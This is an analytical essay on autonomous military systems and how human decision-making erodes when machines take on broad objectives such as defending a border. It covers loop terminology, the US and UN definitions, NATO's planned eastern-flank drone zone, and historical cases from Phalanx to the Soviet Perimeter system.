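# Autonomous military systems in charge of whole strategic objectives, such as defending a border, and the loss of human decision

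## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop, and in which loop?

An autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it on, picks its own targets and fires at them without further human action. Older, simple kinds include sea mines, the radar-guided guns that protect warships and the batteries that shoot down rockets, at least in some of their modes. Newer kinds include drones that circle over an area until they find a radar to strike. Since 2014, governments have discussed limits on such weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on especially harmful arms. Its members decide by consensus.

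Most of that discussion is about whether a person approves each shot, or at least has the chance to stop it. But armed forces are starting to give machines longer and broader tasks. The broadest would be an ongoing objective such as holding a border, where people set the goal and machines handle most of what follows. NATO's plan for sensors and armed unmanned systems along its eastern edge is a step in that direction. A rule about single shots may not cover most of the decisions involved in such a task.

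### One engagement

An engagement is one use of a weapon against a target or small group of targets. It has roughly five steps: detect an object, identify it, decide to attack it, fire, and assess the result. Soldiers and engineers call this a "loop" because the assessment guides the next round of detection.

The usual terms for a person's role appear in *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a talk by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A person is *in* the loop if the machine waits for that person to act before continuing. A person is *on* the loop if the machine carries on without waiting but the person can interrupt it. People are *out* of the loop if the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

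These terms become less clear when applied to a real weapon. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) describes the launch of an AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. After radar detects an object in the air, the pilot establishes that it is hostile, decides to attack and releases the missile. The missile flies to a chosen volume of sky, turns on its own radar, finds the object again and calculates a course to hit it. Afterwards the pilot checks whether the object is still there. The pilot is in the loop if it includes the decision to launch, but no human is in the loop if it covers only the choice of course in the last part of the flight.

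DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the same problem in adaptive cruise control. A driver who steers and sets the speed is in the loop for driving the car, but only on the loop for keeping a distance from the car ahead. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, then discusses the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside its fighters. Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, said the pilot would be "calling plays" for them, like a coach. DiNapoli writes that it is tempting to describe such a pilot as "on the loop", but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

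The CNAS talk suggests specifying the task before asking whether a human is in the loop. A self-driving car brakes and changes lanes by itself, and may choose the route, but presumably a person chooses the destination. For each of these tasks, one can ask whether a person does it, supervises it or has no means of intervening. The machine's intelligence does not settle the answer, since even a very crude machine can kill without a person's permission, while a very capable one can still be made to wait for it.

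"There will always be a human in the loop" is a weak promise unless the speaker says which task the loop contains. It is also inaccurate for the United States. The Providence essay complains that Pentagon officials often reassure audiences this way, although US policy requires a human in the loop only for nuclear weapons. For other weapons, the policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and people disagree about what that requires.

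### Two definitions and a torpedo

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition includes weapons that a supervisor can override, so a weapon with a person on the loop still counts as autonomous. The wording has barely changed since 2012, though the 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

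The main competing definition comes from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still qualifies if a person sets the target's parameters in advance. The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, and 128 countries agreed to the text, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In a United Nations transcript of the closing talks, the chair explains that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers meant it for.

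Most weapons meet both definitions or neither. The AMRAAM meets neither, because the pilot chooses the target. The Israeli Harpy meets both. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2016 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes it as a drone that loiters over an area and strikes any hostile radar it detects, without an operator selecting that particular radar.

The encapsulated torpedo is harder to classify. It waits under water in a guarded area and launches a torpedo at any hostile ship that enters. The Congressional Research Service calls it a stationary "mine", and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of the directive, does not apply to mines. The weapon therefore falls outside the American policy even though it fits the policy's definition. It also identifies, selects and engages targets, as the UN text requires,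 and that text has no exception for mines, though it leaves room for states to exclude some types of system later.

The difference matters in practice because, under the directive, an autonomous weapon must finish its engagements within a time and area that match its commander's intentions, or else break off or ask an operator. That requirement does not apply to the torpedo, which may fire long after its crew has left, perhaps in a channel that merchant ships also use. A plain pressure mine might fall outside both definitions, since it arguably identifies nothing. An earlier UN draft said only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists whether to add "identify" among the issues states debated most during the week it covers.

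For border defense, though, the similarity between the two definitions matters more than their differences. Both describe a weapon and how it selects targets, so neither covers software that chooses a plan while people do the firing. The US directive also expressly excludes systems that are not weapons.

### From the shot to the objective

Suppose an army has to defend forty kilometres of river border. People make decisions about that defence at several levels and weigh different things at each.

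At the level of a single engagement, a gunner or drone pilot has to judge whether the vehicle on the screen is what it appears to be, whether the shot will hit, and whether the rules of engagement allow it. These rules are the military's orders on when, where and against whom its troops may use force.

An attack, such as a strike on a column of trucks at a ford, may contain several engagements. The main duties under the laws of war apply at this level. A commander usually decides whether to attack, often with a lawyer and an intelligence officer available to advise. The commander must distinguish military targets from civilians and take feasible precautions, such as checking the target again or waiting for a bus to pass. Under the rule of proportionality, the commander must also call off the attack if the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain.

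An operation combines attacks and movements over days or weeks to achieve one result, such as stopping the enemy from building up forces on the near bank. A general and a staff decide which stretch of river to hold thinly and which attacks come first. They consider reserves, ammunition and how many of their own soldiers they are prepared to lose.

The level above that is the strategic objective, a goal such as keeping the enemy army out, which takes many operations over weeks or years. Heads of government and their most senior commanders judge how the other side will interpret a given move and what allies will accept, and they decide whether the aim is worth a war and when to stop and negotiate.

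Good decisions at a lower level can still produce a bad one at a higher level. For example, a hundred shots that are each accurate and lawful can amount to an offensive that no minister wanted.

An army defending a border might use a program to analyze all its sensor reports. The program predicts that the enemy will cross at the northern ford, recommends moving the reserve there, and sends the gun crews a ranked list of sixty vehicles on the far bank. A crew member looks at each picture, confirms that it shows a military vehicle, and presses the button. A person is in the loop for every shot, but perhaps nobody has considered whether sixty strikes across the border in one night would start a war, or what would happen in the south with the reserve gone.

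In the second case, a general studies the map and decides to hold the river line, spare the town and never fire across the border. Guns and drones then automatically shoot at any military vehicle that reaches the near bank. A person chose the whole plan, but no person is in the loop for any of the shots.

The first arrangement contains no autonomous weapon under either definition, so a ban on autonomous weapons would allow it and forbid the second. The second isn't necessarily better, because a general with an excellent plan still has no say when a gun misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier. But the two arrangements hand over different decisions, and a rule written for one will mostly fail to cover the other.

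In the late 1950s the United States began to run its continental air defence with a computer system named SAGE. As CNAS (2021) recounts, SAGE combined radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each one, and the operators gave the order. Later it could send updates straight to the "shooters" with no person in between. Sixty years on, Terrence O'Shaughnessy, the general then in charge of continental air defence, told US senators that it was time to move from a "human in the loop" to a "human on the loop", and gave speed as the reason, in testimony that DiNapoli quotes.

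Planning software that proposes targets, plans or orders for a person to accept or reject is called decision support. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date such systems to the 1970s and say they can now generate, evaluate and rank courses of action for a commander. They treat these systems separately from autonomous weapons because the two do not have quite the same faults. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, see AI systems changing from analytic tools into "increasingly directive" members of a human-machine team, which changes where decisions are made. When a program ranks three plans for a general, the general still formally makes the choice, but the program has already determined which plans the general sees.

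### Why older automatic defences drew little protest

Since the 1970s, the US Navy has protected its ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can fire on incoming missiles by itself. The United States later put a land version, C-RAM, at bases in Iraq to stop rockets and mortar shells, and Israel's Iron Dome does similar work. CNAS counted at least thirty countries with similar supervised defences by 2015. These systems choose targets themselves because attacks arrive too fast for people to respond. By a strict definition they are autonomous weapons, but some of the sharpest critics of autonomous weapons call them "automated" instead.

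According to the Congressional Research Service, people worry less about a weapon when its human operators have set close bounds on the place, time and type of target. Phalanx is bounded in all three ways. It defends the ship that carries it, is needed during short-warning attacks, and shoots at objects that behave like missiles. The crew watches it and can physically disable it if it stops obeying commands.

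Limits on target type matter partly because an object's military status can change. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships, from those that are military only through their present use. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon strikes it. This risk is much lower with a tank. The ICRC wants a rule that confines autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. Earlier UN drafts included such a rule, but the 2026 draft dropped it.

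Mines fit the pattern less well, but their history still supports it. Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, calls land and sea mines extremely simple autonomous weapons, used to keep an enemy from crossing or holding territory. In that sense, a minefield is an early machine for holding a border. A mine is tightly limited in place because it stays where someone put it. But a landmine may work for decades, and an anti-personnel mine will explode under anyone who steps on it. Most of the world's states stopped tolerating anti-personnel mines and banned them under a 1997 treaty.

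In addition to the three bounds of place, time and type of target, the Congressional Research Service considers the range of actions open to the machine. It contrasts a landmine or a fixed gun with a robotic tank ordered to guard a perimeter. The tank could have the same three bounds as the gun, but it can also move, and where it goes will affect what happens next.

Some of the bounds have already loosened. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) gave supervised automatic defences an easier path to approval if they protected bases or vehicles with people in them and did not select humans as targets. The 2023 version limits that path to "materiel targets", which still excludes weapons that target people, but extends it to defences located away from the base they protect and to defences of vehicles and vessels with nobody aboard. The Harpy has looser bounds on place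 and time, since it searches an area for as long as it can stay in the air, but it attacks only a narrow type of target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns of a trend towards looser limits on where militaries use such weapons and against what. The UN experts' draft of December 2025 includes place, time and type of target among the things states should restrict, along with the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself.

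### One permission, many shots

A standing authorisation is permission, given once, that covers many later uses of force within stated limits. For example, a captain entering a dangerous strait at dusk might set the ship's gun to automatic, so that it shoots at anything that approaches like a missile until the captain says otherwise. If four missiles arrive nine hours later, the gun engages all four on the basis of that one decision.

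Sentries have always worked under standing permissions too, but a sentry judges each case afresh and may hold fire on seeing a white flag or a child. With an automatic weapon, the permission may be the last human judgement before the shot, so whoever gives it has to foresee the cases the weapon will encounter. The three bounds make that feasible for the captain, who can picture nearly everything the gun might fire at before dawn.

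States already differ over how far such permissions may extend. In the September 2026 talks, Turkey stated its understanding that the UN text allows autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being" and does not require constant direct control in every phase. Discussing the definition, the chair distinguished between authorising an attack on a particular formation that the attack's planners have picked and authorising an attack on a class of targets, within which the system picks. A weapon that works the second way counts as autonomous.

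An authorisation for a border would nearly always name a class of targets, such as "any armed vehicle that crosses the river between the two bridges, until spring". An officer who signs it in November cannot foresee everything that will cross the river by March, even though it specifies a place, a time and a type of target, and looks about as specific on paper as the captain's order. A tank crew might drive across to surrender, or a family might flee in an armoured car that the enemy left behind.

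## How much of a border's defence do machines already run?

Machines do most of the surveillance on heavily guarded borders and a small part of the shooting. No government has said that it lets them decide when to move reserves, strike into a neighbouring country or stop fighting. The division of work between people and machines is less settled for identifying what has crossed, judging whether it is hostile and choosing which weapon to use against it. NATO has been fairly open about how it wants to change this division along its border with Russia and Belarus.

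### The decisions in defending a border

If a drone crosses from Belarus into Latvia, a radar or microphone has to detect it. Then someone or something has to work out whether it is an armed drone, a smuggler's drone, a balloon, or a stray from the war in Ukraine. Even a military drone may not have been meant to attack Latvia. To shoot it down, somebody has to pick a weapon that can reach it and fire. If fifty more follow, a commander may move reserves, and the government may consider striking the drones' launch site. Eventually somebody has to decide that the incident is over.

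| Decision | Who or what decides today | What NATO's plan would change |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Mostly machines, with people at the screens | Sensors in many countries would feed one network |
| Classify a crossing | Software suggests a label and a person usually confirms it | The label could rest on another country's sensors |
| Judge hostile intent | People, except where a rule treats an object's path or presence as proof | No announced change |
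| Assign a weapon | A crew or command post, often with software's help | The network would match sensors to weapons across national boundaries |
| Fire | A person, except for mines and for close-in defences in automatic mode | A person, officials say, though national permissions differ |
| Move reserves | Commanders | No announced change |
| Strike beyond the border | Governments and senior commanders | The zone where machines fight might itself lie beyond the border |
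| Stop | Governments, though a crew can switch off its own weapon | No announced change |

Judging hostile intent is the hardest of these tasks to hand to a machine, because sensors measure position, speed, heat and sound, not intent. Automatic weapons instead treat something measurable as proof of it, such as presence in a minefield or, for Phalanx in its automatic mode, flying like an incoming missile. *Future Unmanned System Technologies*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, puts the land-based Skyshield gun in the same class as Phalanx.

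Those rules fail when innocent people do the same thing as attackers. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier defected by running into South Korea while his own side shot at him. A gun that treated every crossing as an attack would have fired at him too.

The mine is still the border weapon whose use involves the least human judgement, and it is coming back. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

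### NATO's zone without soldiers

The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative began as an American and NATO plan for land forces. General Christopher Donahue, the US Army's commander in Europe, announced it in July 2025 as the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line (Army Times, 2025). The line would run about 3,500 kilometres, from Finland to Romania.

Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, who led the plan's development, gives the fullest account of the reasoning behind it in *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (Manea, 2026). His planners think that Russia could threaten NATO again within about two years of a ceasefire in Ukraine. In 2022 Russia gathered between 150,000 and 190,000 soldiers around Ukraine under the guise of exercises. NATO could not assemble such a force nearly as fast, and Russian missiles and air defences would hinder its reinforcements. The planners worry most that Russia could seize a piece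 of NATO territory before the allies reach a collective decision, then use nuclear threats to keep it.

Their answer is a mostly uncrewed zone with three layers. In the first, ground sensors and long-endurance aircraft find and track Russian forces. Their reports guide cheap attack drones, which disrupt the advance in the second layer. In the third, rockets, artillery and longer-range drones destroy what is left. The zone is meant to reduce Russia's advantage in numbers until NATO's soldiers can manoeuvre and take ground. Rosenberg leaves those tasks to people because uncrewed ground systems do not yet do them well.

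Thomas Lowin, a German brigadier general on NATO's staff, was just as cautious in January 2026, when he became the first NATO general to set out the concept publicly. He told *Welt am Sonntag* in an interview that unmanned systems cannot stop an enemy for long and that "it always comes down to soldiers facing soldiers." *NATO plans unmanned robotic zone on border with Russia and Belarus* (Bondarieva and Tyshchenko, 2026) summarises the interview.

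NATO therefore proposes that machines fight the opening of the battle, not that they take charge of holding the border. But much depends on the opening, including whether the allies are at war at all. If Russia's best plan is to move faster than 32 governments can confer, the machines have to fight before those governments have finished conferring. The officials who describe the zone have said little about who would authorise its activation.

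The location of the "autonomous zone" is also unsettled. Brigadier General Chris Gent, who works on new technology at NATO's land command, told Defense News (2026) that trials were still establishing how deep the zone should be, and that the depth would vary with terrain. In parts of Ukraine, the comparable area, where drones and artillery quickly find and hit anything that moves, extends 15 kilometres or more from the line of contact. A zone that deep on Estonian soil would mean giving up the use of a good deal of Estonia. Brigadier Jamie Murray, deputy commander of the Estonian Division, said in the same report that Estonians want no Russian troops on their territory at all, so the zone "could be conceivably on their side of the border", meaning Russia's.

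Murray was speaking of a war that had already begun after deterrence failed, but the remark still affects the table above. A government normally decides separately, and with some care, whether to strike across a border. If the machines' zone starts on the Russian side, the decision to activate it includes the decision to strike across the border.

### What exists so far

Much less of this exists than the talk of a "kill web" might suggest. (The phrase means a network in which any sensor can pass a target to any suitable weapon. Major General Christopher Norrie used it at a conference in December 2026 for the whole eastern flank, according to Adamowski (2026), in *US Army, European allies weaving 'nation-to-nation kill web' on NATO's eastern flank*.)

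Most of the defences that armies have put in place are conventional. Poland is building bunkers and deploying counter-drone systems under its East Shield programme, and the Baltic states are installing obstacles and sensors. After Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO launched a mission named Eastern Sentry, for which Britain, Denmark, France and Germany promised forces, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Poland and Romania have also received Merops, an American system that sends small interceptor drones against attacking ones. *U.S. Army air defenders in Europe talk the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* (Watkins, 2026) describes a 20-day course near Lipa in Poland that trained only 20 Polish, Romanian and American students on a counter-drone system. Most had no military experience with drones, and at the end of the course they shot down a jet-powered one.

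The data network is further along than the weapons, but it is still being tested. At a four-day event in Wiesbaden in June 2026, engineers used it to send Lithuanian radar data to Finnish equipment of the kind platoon leaders would use. Stars and Stripes (2026) called this the first use of the network across the coalition. According to participants, each country joins the network once, whereas previously every pair of systems needed its own connection. Six countries besides the United States had joined by late June. The network runs permanently, but an Army engineer who helped build it said it was for "both testing and exercises".

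Other trials have tested parts of the zone. Gent told Defense News that German forces used ground robots and counter-drone equipment in Lithuania in September 2025, and that a trial in Finland that December focused on connections between systems. Latvia's mechanised brigade took ground robots on exercise in May 2026. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Layered Counter-UAS Initiative* (2026) describes further events to check that different countries' counter-drone systems work together. Watkins reports on three more sets of US Army trials. One of them, Digital Shield, began as a way to get data from various sensors to the right weapon faster, which is the assignment decision in the table.

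The rest is still a plan. In January 2026 Lowin spoke of a largely automated zone by the end of 2027. By December NATO's land command had a narrower stated goal for that year, an "initial operational capability" against drones, according to Adamowski (2026), in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*. Teige (2026), in *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense*, adds that eight countries, including Latvia, would form the first group and that NATO has given no date for individual Latvian sites. Shooting down drones is the least contentious part of the original idea, since nobody is aboard them. A working counter-drone network in 2027 would be little evidence that machines were ready to fight ground troops.

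Even the narrower goal may be met late. NATO (2026) says its members will invest more than $40 billion in counter-drone equipment over five years, but Rosenberg thinks industry cannot yet build such systems in the numbers needed or replace them quickly enough. According to a leaked report described in Euronews' *Only one in three EU counter-drone systems on track, report warns* (2026), only a third of the European Union's own counter-drone programmes are expected to deliver by 2030.

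### A sensor in one country, a weapon in another

Gent said that sensors along the flank should "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries". An effector is something that acts on the target, such as an interceptor, a gun or a jammer. In Rosenberg's description, one country detects a threat and passes the information to a second country, which can then engage it, so a crew in the second country still decides. Gent's "trigger" could mean the same thing, or it could mean that the sensor's report sets off the weapon.

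Gent apparently considered the stronger meaning at least possible, because he said that NATO countries differ over whether they would allow autonomous sensors to fire weapons, a hurdle that arises only with that meaning. Lowin said earlier, according to UNN, that each member state has to decide for itself about the initiative. Rosenberg lists "autonomy authorities", presumably the rules on what a machine may do without human approval, among the remaining gaps, and expects policy and engineering to close them.

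It is not obvious how allies with different rules on human approval would share an air-defence network. In a hypothetical case, a Lithuanian radar picks up a drone heading for Latvia, and the best-placed interceptor is Latvian. Lithuania lets its software label the drone hostile, while Latvia requires an officer to approve each shot. The Latvian officer approves this one, relying on a label that no Latvian has checked and perhaps no Lithuanian either. Latvia still decides whether to fire, but it relies on Lithuania's system to judge whether the drone is hostile. The allies could instead apply the strictest country's rules to everyone, which would protect human judgement about targets but give up some of the speed they are building the network to gain.

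The differences are sharper in peacetime. Drones have already entered several countries on the flank from the direction of Russia, and Gent said this raises the questions of whether to shoot and where the wreckage might land. A country that would let a network fire freely during an invasion may want a minister consulted before it fires over a town in peacetime. The network would use the same sensors and interceptors in both cases, so its permissions have to change with the political situation, and a person has to decide when that situation has changed.

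### What officials promise about people

NATO officials regularly say that people will stay in charge. Lowin said that any decision to use lethal weapons would "always be under human responsibility", SpaceWar reported. The Asia Business Daily took this to mean that a human would issue the final order to attack. That is a stronger commitment than the one Lowin made, because a commander who sets a gun to automatic and leaves it unattended is still responsible for whatever it shoots.

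Later statements are firmer about human control over firing. TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*, from August 2026, reports that the drones will not attack unprompted and that human operators will have the final say on each strike. Major Ben Schiff, who manages the data network, told the site that "the humans are deciding what the drone does" without having to fly it, since the army does not have a million pilots. His words could describe an operator who picks out one truck or one who gives a drone standing authorisation to attack any armoured vehicle on a certain road, though TechRadar's account points to approval of each strike.

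According to its official text on autonomous systems, NATO also applies six principles to AI in defence, including lawfulness, responsibility and "governability". The principles apply to the whole initiative, but none reserves a particular decision for a person.

The promises concern firing, which is only one of the eight decisions, and the plan changes the earlier steps more. *NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises internal documents, obtained by the German newspaper *Bild*, that describe an effort to shorten the time between spotting a target and hitting it. In the older procedure, a drone reported a target to headquarters, analysts checked it, and an order to fire went down the chain. Most of the time saved would come from the checking. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American group that campaigns for missile defences, says the time from detection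 to strike along the flank has already fallen to as little as three to five minutes.

JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* proposes using AI to increase NATO's capacity to produce targets more than tenfold without adding staff. It says NATO still has to answer major questions about the human's relationship to AI in choosing targets and how far to delegate authority. With ten times the targets and the same staff, each target would get about a tenth of the human attention, even if a person approved every strike.

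### Korea, Gaza and Ukraine

South Korea tested armed robot sentries on its border with the North well before NATO had any such plan. Samsung Techwin's SGR-A1, a machine gun with cameras and heat sensors, can detect a person at a distance and play a request for a password through a loudspeaker. The Demilitarized Zone suits this kind of machine because it is about four kilometres wide and almost nobody lives there. This makes it unusually simple to identify who has crossed, although defectors cross in the same way as infiltrators.

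Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, counts the Korean and Israeli border guns as autonomous weapons. The Korean gun can operate autonomously, but soldiers have probably not used it that way. A Samsung Techwin engineer told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2007 that a human should make the final decision to shoot, but the magazine also reported that the gun had an automatic mode. South Korea has published little about how it has used the guns since, and there is no good public evidence that one has ever fired on a person autonomously. On the available evidence, the machine monitored the border and classified what it detected, while a soldier judged intent and fired.

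Saxon found a similar gap between assurance and capability in Israel's Harpy, a drone that hunts radars. The manufacturer wrote to Saxon in 2015 that a person was always in the loop when the system acquired targets, but its promotional material described the Harpy as detecting, engaging and destroying radars autonomously. An outside observer can't resolve such a conflict by looking at the weapon, because whether a person is involved may depend on a setting.

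Israel's guns on the Gaza fence left more of the decision to people. From around 2008 the army placed machine guns in small armoured towers along the fence. Soldiers in control rooms watched the camera feeds, aimed with a joystick and fired when a commander approved. These are remotely operated weapons under the definitions used at the UN and the Pentagon, even if Saxon's typology classes them differently.

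Israel's remotely operated defences on the Gaza border failed almost completely on 7 October 2023. Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on cameras, communications towers and some of the guns, and its fighters broke through the fence in dozens of places. They overran the base at Nahal Oz, where many of the soldiers who monitored the cameras worked. *The New York Times* reported that week that the army had relied too heavily on remote equipment that the attackers could easily disable. Soldiers still had full authority over every shot, but they could no longer see the border through the cameras or fire the guns remotely.

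Automation was only part of the day's failure, because people had also made serious mistakes in decisions that were theirs alone. Some of the watchers had reported unusual training near the fence for months, but their superiors did not believe that Hamas intended a large attack. The army had moved troops away to the West Bank, and reinforcements took hours to reach many of the villages.

A gun able to fire without its control room might have kept fighting if the drones had missed it, which is an argument for autonomy. But that gun would also have been there in 2018 and 2019, when thousands of Palestinians protested along the fence week after week, and it would have had to distinguish a demonstrator with wire cutters from the first man of a raid. Human soldiers did this badly, and shot and killed many protesters.

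Ukraine comes closest to the battlefield that NATO expects. Major Eduards Šinkūns of Latvia's mechanised brigade told Defense News that vehicles no longer move in the area between the two armies, because drones and artillery destroy any that do. In that sense drones hold much of the front, but people fly most of them. A pilot watches a video feed, chooses a target and steers towards it. Some drones can steer themselves for the last few hundred metres once the pilot has marked the target, so they can still hit it if jamming cuts the pilot's link.

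Gent cited press reports that Ukraine captured a position in April 2026 with unmanned systems alone, as proof that the autonomous zone "is here right now". If the reports are right, the capture is notable because planners still reserve taking ground for soldiers. It is weaker evidence about who made the decisions. Ukrainian troops generally drive their ground robots by remote control, and Gent did not claim that the machines had chosen the position or planned the assault. "Unmanned" means that no soldiers were at the position, but they may well have been a few kilometres back, making much the same decisions as before. In July, three months after the reported capture, Rosenberg judged that uncrewed ground systems do not manoeuvre or take ground particularly well.

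### Other objectives that could go to machines whole

Defending a border is one of several standing objectives that a government might want machines to take over. National missile defence looks like the most natural candidate, because the target is narrow, the time is short, and an interceptor that hits a warhead in space kills nobody. In the American system against intercontinental missiles, software works out which interceptors could reach an incoming warhead, and soldiers at consoles in Alaska and Colorado authorise the launch under rules their superiors set in advance. A missile from North Korea would take about half an hour to arrive, which gives the soldiers a little time to decide.

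The planned successor, Golden Dome, would leave less time for a human decision. It is supposed to include interceptors in orbit that strike a missile while its engines are still burning, a phase that lasts roughly three to five minutes. Detection and the interceptor's flight take up most of that time. A president could hardly approve each shot, so somebody would have to approve a whole class of shots beforehand. Those shots could hit a satellite launch by mistake, because a rocket carrying a satellite resembles a missile in its first minutes, and shooting it down over the country that launched it could start a war. Missile defence is fairly easy to delegate over a country's own territory, but intercepting missiles over another country raises most of the problems of an armed border.

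Denying a strait to a fleet is closer to border defence. Under an American concept for the Taiwan Strait called Hellscape, uncrewed boats and aircraft would attack a Chinese invasion force. Rosenberg says that it shares its "intellectual DNA" with the plan for NATO's eastern flank. Both are meant to stop a quick seizure by a larger force. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, told *The Washington Post* in 2024 that Hellscape would make the invaders miserable for a month and gain time for everything else. As in Europe, machines would fight the first phase and people the rest, although this first phase would be long. The strait is also full of merchant ships. War would not by itself change their civilian status, but China might use some of them to carry troops.

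The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation, the objective with the highest stakes, in the 1980s. It feared that an American strike might kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, so it built a system called Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership could activate the system in a crisis. Sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as light, radiation and shocks in the ground. If these appeared and contact with the leadership was lost, authority to retaliate passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

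Soviet designers had considered a version with no officers, in which the computer would launch by itself, but according to Hoffman the leadership rejected it. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter and was one of Hoffman's main sources, thought the system made war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate it and wait, instead of launching at once for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. Yarynich hoped the duty officers would also be reluctant to launch. Nobody knows whether they would have been, since they would have had minutes to decide, with strong evidence that their country had been destroyed and nobody left to ask.

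Perimeter comes closer than any other known system to being in charge of a whole strategic objective. People decided in advance what should happen, a machine assessed whether the conditions had been met, and the order to fire could then reach missiles all over the country without the national leadership. But someone had to turn it on, and someone else had to launch. Retaliation is also simpler than holding a border, because it happens once, in response to an event that is hard to mistake for anything else. A machine in charge of a border would have to classify smaller and more ambiguous events every night. So far, governments have let machines make that kind of assessment only in narrow cases, such as a gun that protects one ship from missiles.

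## How does authority pass from single shots to a whole objective?

A machine could end up in charge of a border without any government deciding to put it there. The more likely route is a series of smaller decisions, each of which solves a real problem for the officers who make it. Gun crews have too little time or too few people, and headquarters staffs have more to plan than they can think through. Automation is spreading at both levels, and as software connects them, the people in between have less to decide.

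### A hundred seconds

Suppose a radar on the river border detects an attack drone 5 kilometres from a town. The drone flies at 50 metres per second, so it will arrive in 100 seconds. The defenders want to stop it at least a kilometre from the town, using an interceptor that launches from the town and flies at 80 metres per second. The interceptor takes 12.5 seconds to fly that kilometre, and the drone covers 625 metres in that time, so the interceptor must launch within 67.5 seconds of the first detection. If an operator needs 60 seconds to examine the track, check for friendly aircraft and decide, there is time to do this once, but not to phone anyone about the decision.

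Short warning does not by itself force anyone to remove the operator, because a sensor with ten kilometres more range would add 200 seconds. A large number of tracks is harder to deal with. At 60 seconds each, 300 tracks an hour fully occupy five operators, and 3,000 fully occupy fifty. Filling one seat around the clock takes a little over four people on forty-hour weeks, so fifty seats would need about 210 trained operators for one stretch of river.

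Even that assumes the drones arrive at a steady rate, and an attacker would probably send them together. If fifty appear at once, five operators can decide on five of them in the first minute and will be too late for the other forty-five. To give every drone a minute of attention, the army would need fifty people at their screens all night, most of them idle until the raid came.

Approving tracks in batches takes much less staff time. Software could group everything that crosses the river below 300 metres without a friendly signal, and one officer could approve the whole group. If an hour's tracks go through as a single batch, 3,000 decisions become one, and a minute's thought comes to a fiftieth of a second per track. The officer is now judging a rule about what counts as an attack. That may be sensible, but the officer has to think beforehand of cases like a light aircraft with a broken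 transponder, because nobody will be looking at its track. After approving the same kind of batch every night for a month, the officer has little reason not to approve it in advance, as a standing authorisation.

### How many machines one person can run

Engineers ran into similar arithmetic when they tried to let one person run several robots. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a formula for the number a person can handle, which they called fan-out:

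fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

A robot's neglect time is how long it can work acceptably without attention, and its interaction time is how long a person needs to put it back on course. If a patrol drone can fly by itself for nine minutes and then needs one minute of instruction, one operator can run ten drones, because the other nine can fly unattended while the operator instructs one. This number of drones per operator is called the fan-out.

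An army with too few operators can raise the number of drones each operator runs only by letting each drone do more by itself or by having the operator spend less time on each. If a drone can operate by itself for eighteen minutes, one person can run nineteen. If the operator instead cuts each interaction to six seconds, one person can run ninety-one, though six seconds is about enough to read a label and press a button.

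The formula assumes that robots need help one at a time and that the operator can switch between them instantly. Mary Cummings, then at MIT, and her colleagues later added waiting time, because robots queue for attention and the operator needs a moment to work out what each has been doing. This lowers the estimate, sometimes by a lot. Battle probably lowers it further, because jamming or an ambush that disrupts one drone is likely to disrupt its neighbours at once. The formula also measures only whether the robots keep working, so a high fan-out doesn't show that the operator understood any of the decisions.

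### When the enemy cuts the link

An operator needs a link to the drone, and the enemy can jam it, so designers have to decide beforehand what a drone does when it loses contact. It can fly home, circle, land or carry on with its last order. Only the last option still threatens the enemy, so an army that loses many drones to jamming has a strong reason to choose it, even though the enemy can then end human control by jamming the link.

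When a drone loses contact with its pilot, how much control the pilot keeps depends on the last order. A Ukrainian drone finishing its run at a truck the pilot has already marked has little left to decide, while one ordered to find any armoured vehicle beyond the next ridge must choose its own target. The Pentagon's 2012 directive separated these cases by barring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from picking new targets after losing contact.

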